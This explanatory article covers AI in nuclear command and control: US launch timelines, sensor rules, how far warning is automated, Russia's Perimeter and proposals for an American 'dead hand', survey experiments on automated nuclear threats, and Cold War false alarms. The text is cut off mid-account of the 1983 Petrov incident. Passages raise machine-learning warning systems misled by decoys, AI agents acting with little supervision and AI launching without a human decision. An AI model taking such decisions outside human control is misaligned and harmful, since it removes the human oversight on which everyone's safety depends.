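# AI and Nuclear War: Early Warning, Command, Escalation and the Risk of a Takeover During Conflict

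## How nuclear warning and launch decisions work

Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the risk of nuclear war because software can help to detect an attack, advise the people who must respond to it, or track the weapons on which an opponent's deterrent depends. A mistake or a deception in any of these tasks might start a war or speed one up. Some writers on AI safety also worry that a major war could give an AI system, or people using one, the chance to seize power. Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs a way to learn that it is under attack, decide what to do and get an order to its forces. The people, procedures, sensors and links that do this make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

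The American system has the fullest public record. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* lists five functions: detecting an attack and identifying its type, planning strikes and revising the plans, holding conferences among decision-makers, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space that share this work. Much of the equipment is decades old. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with those forces in 27 months (quoted in Peter Hayes, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, 2026). He said he could not really explain why, because engineers had built the network 50 years earlier with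 so many different pathways.

### One warning, minute by minute

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for roughly the first four to seven minutes of flight, and infrared satellites can detect the heat. Large ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed into their view. Officers then assess what the sensors have detected. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes their job based on a 2011 rulebook, which Strategic Command released in part under freedom-of-information law and which later rules may have replaced. The officers distinguish the event from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, judge from its location and heading whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and pass the result to the command centers.

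In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, laid out a timeline of the U.S. launch decision process if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. The timeline is an expert's estimate, not an official one.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the exhaust and send the data to the warning teams |
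| 4 | The teams must report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
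| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and decides |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

In this timeline, the president has at most seven minutes to decide, from the end of the briefing at minute 10 to the order at minute 17. The radars report during the same period, and if their confirmation arrives at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to act on it. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. A separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority cites analysts who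 allow less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Much of the disagreement probably comes from measuring from different starting points.

Launching takes up little of the half hour. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. Most of the time is spent finding out what is happening and telling people about it, and the military hopes software can shorten this part.

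A missile from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that. Fifteen minutes into Blair's timeline, the president has not yet given an order, and the first US missile is still seven minutes from leaving its silo. In an attack from a nearby submarine, either every step would have to run faster than Blair supposed, or the president would decide after the first explosions. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines offshore would probably reach their targets undetected.

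The conference at the center of the timeline only advises the president, who alone can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but according to the Congressional Research Service brief, doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Blair adds that in both exercises and real events, some senior advisers fail to join the call in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. An aide carries a case of prepared war plans known as the "football", and the president carries a card with the identification codes.

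The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. Crews receive and decode it, check that it is authentic, and open the coded locks on the weapons. Strategic Command requires the armed services to estimate how reliably this process works. Hayes reports that the command grades one of the airborne radio links as satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96. Those tests measure whether a valid order gets through. The separate calculation of whether a warhead will reach its target assumes a correct order. Lewis writes that there is no way to countermand the order once it has gone out, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

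### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

The United States bases its attack assessments on what the Congressional Research Service primer describes as "two independent information sources using different physical principles", normally infrared satellites and radar. This is called dual phenomenology, and it is used because something that causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble a rocket's exhaust to a satellite, but it returns no radar echo. Radar can also pick up a piece of space debris, but no satellite will have detected a hot plume beneath it.

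Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of sensor misreads one suspicious event in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same event only once in a million. The rule's benefit depends entirely on that independence. A fault in the computers that combine the two data streams, or in the display that officers look at, can corrupt both at once, and some of the Cold War's false alarms began in roughly this way.

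Officers may also contact the president before the rule is met. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the United States issues an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's account, officers contact the president between minutes 4 and 9, based on satellite data, and radar detects the attack no earlier than minute 10. The two accounts are consistent only if the rule applies to the formal confirmation of an attack and not to the first call. In Blair's account, at least, the president begins to consider retaliation based on evidence from one kind of sensor.

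Standards are looser for regional warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies abroad. These missiles arrive so soon that commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one, and Hayes quotes Strategic Command accepting "the increased likelihood of false event reports" in exchange for speed. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a warning message, which guards against mistakes. In a crisis, when a mistake would matter most, the site commander may reduce that to one. The same satellites feed the regional and strategic systems, and Hayes fears that an error in the regional system could spread through the strategic one within minutes. That fear is hard to test because there are no public data on how many events the warning centers now detect and dismiss each day. Strategic Command accepts that operators can adjust the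 rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

### Why a state might launch before impact

Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors have detected an attack but before any warhead has exploded. (American officials usually say "launch under attack".) The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, traces the idea to US war plans, which called for destroying Soviet and Chinese command centers, missile sites and air bases as early as possible. Planners who intend to hit the other side's missiles first will expect the other side to do the same. A president who waits may lose the missiles in fixed silos, along with the means of sending orders. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair dated the American protocol to the early 1960s, when planners facing missiles that could arrive in 30 or 15 minutes concluded that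 they had to be able to respond before their own command system was destroyed. Soviet measures against the same threat included Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership.

Another answer is to have weapons that an attacker cannot find. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and missile submarines on patrol are the usual example. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start to fire at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president who trusts the submarines to survive can wait through the early minutes and still be able to retaliate.

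The Biden administration's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says the United States keeps the capability to launch during an attack but "does not rely" on it, and has arranged its forces to withstand a first strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* welcomed that statement but objected that the whole posture still exists so that a president could have ten minutes to decide. Both descriptions are accurate. A president does not have to launch during an attack, but the option remains, and an adviser can press for it.

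People who want to give up the option of launching quickly argue that a president without it would have to wait for better information. Its defenders, as the Congressional Research Service summarizes them, reply that the president is already free to wait, that nobody today would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out surprise attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed response strengthens deterrence. The second reply is much stronger in peacetime than during a war, when everyone expects an attack.

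Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It can depend on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If the missile inside carries ten, the attacker gains by striking first, because it uses two warheads to eliminate ten. If the missile carries only one, the attacker uses more warheads than it eliminates. For this reason, according to the 2022 review, the United States loads its land-based missiles with a single warhead day to day, although it could put more on some of them. The Biden administration also cited crisis stability in arguing against taking missiles off alert, saying that doing so would give an opponent more incentive in a crisis to attack or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure.

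Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it is inadvertent when nobody intended the step to have that effect. This can easily happen through NC3 because many of its satellites and radio links also carry ordinary military traffic. Saltini and colleagues call this overlap "entanglement", a common term. A state that disabled a shared satellite to win a conventional battle might convince its opponent that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

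### Who can give the order

Russia, like the United States, runs a vast Cold War-era network under a single decision-maker. Britain leaves the decision to its prime minister and France to its president. India and Pakistan formally have collective bodies. India's prime minister chairs a Political Council, supported by an Executive Council, and Pakistan's prime minister leads a National Command Authority that works through a military staff, the Strategic Plans Division. These bodies might not decide collectively during a missile attack. Blair, asked about leaders with the power to launch, named India's Narendra Modi alongside Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, and said that Modi had his own nuclear "suitcase". India and Pakistan both keep their command hubs near the seat of government, which makes a single point of failure more likely. Because they are neighbors, they have far less than half an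 hour of warning.

China's command system is simpler than those of the United States and Russia and has no Cold War hardware, so China can adopt new technology faster. China also has a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The United States has never adopted such a policy. According to Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, American reform proposals used to deal with unauthorized launches by subordinates, but now focus on preventing a president from ordering an unwise first strike.

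The Pentagon is planning new guidance that puts more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes in regional wars, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Leaders in a regional war might have hours or days to decide instead of minutes, but they would depend more on regional warning systems, where the tolerance for false reports is higher.

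### Three kinds of AI

People use "AI" in this field for three technologies that go wrong in different ways.

Fixed-rule automation follows rules its programmers wrote in advance. Early-warning software has long worked this way, raising an alert when processed sensor data pass a preset limit, such as a heat signature of a certain strength. Engineers can read and test the rule, and the same input always produces the same output. The software fails when it applies the rule to a situation its programmers did not anticipate.

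Engineers instead train machine learning software on many recorded sensor events, and it adjusts itself until it can sort them correctly. Saltini and colleagues expect such systems to separate threats from normal activity faster, and to merge satellite, radar and other data into one picture with fewer false positives. But nobody has a recording of a real nuclear missile attack, so the examples have to come from test flights, space launches, conventional wars and simulation. A system that does very well on those may still misjudge a real attack or freak weather, with no outward sign of error. An opponent who learns how the system sorts events could also design a decoy that it would misclassify. If one model processes both the infrared and the radar data, its mistakes affect both, which reduces the independence that the two-sensor rule needs.

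Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language, would work further from the sensors, as analysts or advisers. Their errors appear in fluent prose, such as a confident summary of an adversary's intentions that contains a wrong inference. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, judged them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. The models have become much more capable since then, which weakens the charge of brittleness more than that of opacity. Shanahan worries even more about agents, AI systems that can act across networks with little or no supervision, because enforcing what an agent must not do is far harder than giving it a task. He also worries about the use of language models outside NC3. An analyst in a conventional intelligence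 office might draft a paragraph with one, a colleague might copy that paragraph into a broader assessment, and the president's advisers would have no way of knowing where it came from. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

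## How far nuclear command is automated, from warning to launch

The closer software is to the launch of a weapon, the fewer people can catch its mistakes before they lead to nuclear war. A false report of an attack uses up part of the few minutes a president has to decide, while a false prediction that a pump will fail wastes a maintenance crew's afternoon. The table starts with the uses furthest from launch and gives the public record for the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way.

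| Stage | Task for software | United States | Russia, China, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and cybersecurity | Predict breakdowns, detect intruders in networks | In use, with more planned | Unknown |
| Sensor processing | Detect and track launches, merge data from many sensors | Fixed-rule software in use, some machine learning | Fixed-rule software in use, details secret |
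| Assessment | Help people judge what an event means | Planned, present extent secret | Experts report interest, extent secret |
| Options and targeting | Propose strikes and compare their results | In use for conventional war, nuclear use unknown | Nuclear use unknown |
| Transmission of orders | Carry a launch order, or pass on the authority to give one | Use of AI unknown | Russia: Perimeter, possibly still active. Others: unknown |
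| Launch | Fire without a human decision | Policy rules it out | China, Britain and France have publicly committed to human control. Russia has not |

### Maintenance, sensors and assessment

The US Air Force wants AI to help it keep the Minuteman III, its land-based missile, in service long past the planned retirement date. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026), maintenance data are spread across 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants a single AI interface for all of them. The missiles may have to last until they are 66 years old, or even 80. Such software usually learns from past breakdowns which signs come before a failure, so that crews can repair the part early (Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). Mistakes at this stage do little harm. But a single interface could also show an intruder which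 missiles are out of order, so it would need good protection. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) names the cybersecurity of NC3 as one area where work on AI continues.

In early warning, fixed-rule software detects a missile's launch and works out its path, and officers check the result. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing systems semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have been cautious here and have preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and predict.

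Some machine learning now runs alongside the older software. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, uses a program called Pathfinder to merge data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner treat Pathfinder as part of early warning but do not say whether the officers who confirm a missile attack rely on it. If they do, one program may be handling evidence that the two-sensor rule is supposed to keep independent.

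Much less is certain about how far assessment is automated. Mishra and Reiner list programs that scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension, and others that use the movements of an opponent's forces to estimate the risk of an attack. Their account mostly covers what such programs can do, so it is unclear how many the United States has installed.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in written testimony in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the testimony, which Mishra and Reiner quote, he also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in nuclear systems, so a gap remained in 2025. Mishra and Reiner nonetheless think adoption is gaining momentum, mainly because official language has changed since the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI.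 That change shows that commanders now want the technology, but it is weak evidence about equipment.

Cotton also promised that a human would stay in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. Having a "human in the loop" usually means that a weapon can't be used unless a person decides to use it. Cotton's promise is broader than a ban on automatic launch, because "informing" also covers the warnings and advice that reach the president. It still allows AI in that work, since an officer who reads a machine's summary and passes it up the chain is also a human in the loop.

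### Planning tools and the Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants the whole military to move much faster. In a memorandum of January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the secretary orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading American models, at all levels of classification.

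The secretary wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He counts testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers and users intend.

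The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but this proves little because further projects are in a classified annex. Project Grant, one of the seven public projects, is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure", which may or may not include nuclear deterrence. The secretary also told every combatant command, with no exception for Strategic Command, to name at least three AI projects of its own within 30 days.

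Scharre and Depp, two defense analysts who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, judged in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the department. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

One reason may be that nuclear planners have less use for AI. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, points out that in a conventional campaign a military must find, strike and then check thousands of moving targets, while nuclear war plans mostly cover large targets that planners chose long ago. This is persuasive for cities and missile silos, but much less so for mobile missiles and submarines, which are hard to find. Mishra and Reiner report that analysts already use image-recognition software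 to look for both.

Scharre and Depp are probably right that nuclear AI is a low priority for the department, but AI can still enter nuclear work. Strategic Command's planners are among the three million people due to get GenAI.mil. An officer could use it to summarize intelligence or draft a comparison of strike options even if no one had approved a nuclear AI program. Shanahan feared that machine-written text would spread from conventional offices into nuclear assessments, and the memorandum makes that more likely.

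In the United States, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this provision because it is a statute. The public record does not show whether AI is used to check or transmit launch orders.

### What the other four states disclose

Little public information exists about the other four, so the European Leadership Network, a think tank, commissioned surveys of the literature from each country and held confidential discussions among experts. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports that all five states already have older, rule-based AI in NC3 and see value in newer AI for following events, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. They also agree on keeping humans in the loop, although Saltini found it unclear how far they mean the same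 thing by that. The project took place in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and is better evidence of what the states want than of what they have installed.

The evidence on China is mostly indirect. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published. None mentioned AI for nuclear decisions. But a military would be unlikely to publish requests for its most secret nuclear projects, so the study is better evidence of China's conventional priorities, such as drone swarms and software that merges battlefield data. Singer's stronger point is that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch, and that Chinese leaders want AI to tighten control from Beijing. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control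 of nuclear weapons.

Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control. Both keep most or all of their warheads on submarines, so they probably have less to gain from speeding up a launch decision.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that Russia has made no comparable pledge. Russia inherited Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership.

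### Perimeter

Schwartz and Horowitz describe how Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, works:

1. Someone activates the system.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detect one, the system checks for a working communications link to the leadership.
4. If there is no link, the system treats the leaders as dead and transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

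Most writers call Perimeter semi-automatic because the official in the bunker still has to act. It follows fixed rules and does not need AI in the modern sense. Schwartz and Horowitz think it may still be active in some form.

This design is safer than launch on warning in one respect: Perimeter responds to explosions on the ground, so a satellite false alarm caused by sunlight cannot set it off. A leader who trusts it also has less reason to hurry, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving the next half hour. The main danger is that a single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion could coincide with a broken communications link, which would satisfy both conditions. The official would then have to decide alone, with poor information and good reason to think that the country's leaders were dead.

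### A dead hand for the United States

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which called for an American counterpart. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave the United States less time to respond. An attack might cripple NC3 before the president could give an order, or the president might rush into a bad and escalatory decision. With an automated system, retaliation would follow anyway, and an enemy who knew this would be less likely to attack.

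American submarines would probably survive a surprise attack on Washington, but their crews would still need an order, and the people entitled to give it might be dead. Automation is one way to deal with this problem. A government can also keep successors in different places, or authorize commanders in advance to act if the leadership is gone, although a rogue officer could misuse that authority.

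The danger of an American dead hand would depend heavily on what triggers it. If it waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, false warnings would not matter much. If it had to launch before the first warhead landed, it would have to act on early-warning data, and a false alarm could start a war without a person checking it first.

Very few scholars favor automating nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz collect objections to it, including that automated systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX did in the fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. Speed makes such failures harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be undone. An attacker might also hack the system, either to start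 a war or to prevent retaliation.

### Why automation might make a threat believable

The case for a dead hand rests partly on the difficulty of making nuclear threats believable. Carrying out a threat against a country that can retaliate would be close to suicide, so that country may not believe it. Strategists often compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it can no longer swerve, and so wins as long as the other driver still can.

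Leaders can tie their own hands like this by making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, putting forces on high alert or delegating launch authority to junior officers. In each case a person still has to choose to fire, a choice that a computer would remove. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's point that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

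A threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. Suppose the threatened state would lose 1 unit by giving way and 50 units in a nuclear strike. On average, it does better to give way if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 2 percent. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance". An automated system could raise the state's estimate of the chance of a strike, both because fear would not stop a machine from launching and because the machine might launch by mistake.

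An automated retaliation system can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War, so the system could guarantee retaliation but did little to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a shorter article about their research. They are more worried about a state that announces such a system to get away with an invasion.

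That state would have to persuade others that the system was really on. An outsider can see that a steering wheel is missing, but not whether software is running or whether a leader has kept a secret override. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target only has to think the claim might be true. A government could make the claim more believable with a demonstration, or with public statements that would be damaging to retract.

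### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes threats more effective. In the scenario, set in 2030 after the war in Ukraine has ended, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin, still in power, threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

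In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI will launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the second, they also confirm that the automated system is on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether Britain should join other NATO forces in crossing it.

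| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version, with milder wording | Each MP read both versions, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 percent in both versions |
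| Support for crossing the red line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

For the milder wording in the second and third studies, Schwartz and Horowitz cut a sentence in which a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. They reasoned that a real system might well have an override.

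The theory is that automation makes the threat more believable, and that people who believe it are more willing to back down. Only Study 1, which used the strongest wording, found clear evidence for both effects. In Study 2, people found the automated threat more believable but were not reliably more willing to yield. The MPs were more willing to yield to the automated threat, even though they thought a Russian strike was equally likely in both versions.

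Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily accept an unprecedented automated threat as an excuse for backing down. The study's design might also have affected the answers, since MPs who saw both versions could have guessed that the researchers expected different answers. But then their estimates of Russian nuclear use would probably have differed too.

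The effects are also modest. In Study 1, the share who "strongly opposed" crossing the red line rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent with automation, but 42 to 47 percent still supported crossing it. Respondents knew Britain had a treaty obligation to defend Estonia, and some probably thought Putin was bluffing.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to harm the country that made them by increasing hostility toward it and support for military spending in the target country. In the public samples, they found no significant increase in either. Any nuclear threat, automated or not, had already made people so hostile to Russia that automation could add little hostility.

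The experiments probably overstate what a real leader could achieve. Intelligence agencies told the respondents that the system was on, but a real government would doubt this. Answering a survey about a nuclear crisis is also very different from sitting in a cabinet during one. Schwartz and Horowitz take the MPs' unchanged estimates as a sign that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". Still, a modest advantage might tempt some leaders in a crisis they badly wanted to win.

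### Would a leader give up the decision?

Singer thinks no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or in the future. The system would have to resist every attempt by an opponent to manipulate its inputs, and there are no data on nuclear wars to train it with. But Singer's main argument is political. Leaders have great confidence in their own judgment and would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. In a democracy, proposing such a system would end careers, since only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In Singer's view, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 that AI should not make the decision because neither would ever have considered letting AI make it.

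Perimeter provides mixed evidence for this argument. The Soviet leadership was authoritarian and kept tight control over its weapons, yet it approved a machine that could transfer launch authority automatically. Technical barriers did not prevent this because Perimeter relied on a few sensors and a fixed rule, which needed no training data. Public opinion didn't either, because the public did not know about the system.

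However, Perimeter left authority with leaders who were alive and able to reach their forces. Perimeter transferred it only when the leaders seemed to be dead, and then to a person. This is consistent with a narrower version of Singer's claim, that leaders will not give up the launch decision while they can still make it themselves.

Singer also describes the pressure that might lead other governments to build something similar. He warns that hypersonic glide weapons could cut the time for verifying an attack and weighing a response to less than ten minutes, and he worries that people would make rushed decisions. Lowther and McGiffin start from much the same fear but conclude that a machine should be ready to retaliate.

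The narrower claim makes the Estonian scenario look unlikely. Putin would have to let a computer start a nuclear war while he was alive and able to decide for himself, and Perimeter is not a precedent for that. A system that acts only after the leader's death is easier to imagine, because the leader would give up no power by approving it. It is especially plausible in a state that fears a sudden attack on its leadership and has no submarines it could rely on to survive.

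## False alarms: what AI could prevent and what it could cause

A leader who keeps the launch decision can still launch because of a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack that is not happening. The warning system can also miss an attack by failing to report a real one in time. With a given set of sensors and software, reducing one error tends to increase the other. If engineers set a satellite to report only very bright heat sources, it will ignore most sunlit clouds, but it may also ignore a missile with a dim exhaust. If they lower the threshold, it will report the dim missile and many more clouds.

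Choosing which wavelengths a satellite detects involves a similar trade-off. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that American warning satellites look for infrared light that air strongly absorbs, and Russian ones appear to do the same. The air absorbs most of the sunlight reflected from clouds, but it also hides missiles until they have climbed at least 10 kilometers. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to get fewer false alarms.

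Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American missile warning system after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), called the balance between missing launches and overwhelming officers with alerts "a continuing problem". In 1979 officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every five days. Only a few of these events led to a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater counted four such conferences in 1979 and 1980. One was about an old rocket falling out of orbit. William Odom, a White House military aide, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that another followed a real Soviet training launch, because the area where one of the missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and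 the tip of Oregon. Faults in NORAD's computers caused the other two.

### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was using attack-simulation software to test its computers, and the data somehow crossed into the live warning system. Many accounts mistakenly blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

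Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the attack false in less than six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, filed with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off anyway, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also defending the system.

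NORAD then built a separate test center for $16 million so that nobody would have to test software on the live system, as Congress's auditors reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). The Soviet Union had already had a similar accident in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site, showing it off to a visiting party official, ran a simulated Chinese attack on the combat computer without telling headquarters. The alarm reached the General Staff. A command center called it off about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

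The American failures of 1980 began in equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages for other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip started replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. The number soon jumped to 200, and a few minutes later the screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Pentagon screens showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Officers suspected an error almost from the start because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern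 of a real attack, and command posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour.

Engineers changed the software to catch the error, but on June 6 the error got through again and the bomber crews restarted their engines. Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980) that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. NORAD stopped using test messages that looked like attack warnings, added automatic checks and gave its officers a screen showing what they were sending to everyone else.

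According to Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, one of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. The hour and the figure of 2,200 fit June well, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November.

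Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views are defensible, since crews prepared to take off but nobody came close to ordering a strike. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcome might have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests. This worry is realistic because the Soviet training launch that had prompted a conference took place in March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had happened together, officers who checked the sensors would have found real missiles in the air.

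### Sunlight and a research rocket

On September 26, 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov ran the center that handled data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong, but could not confirm the launches on the satellite's visual display. Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before.

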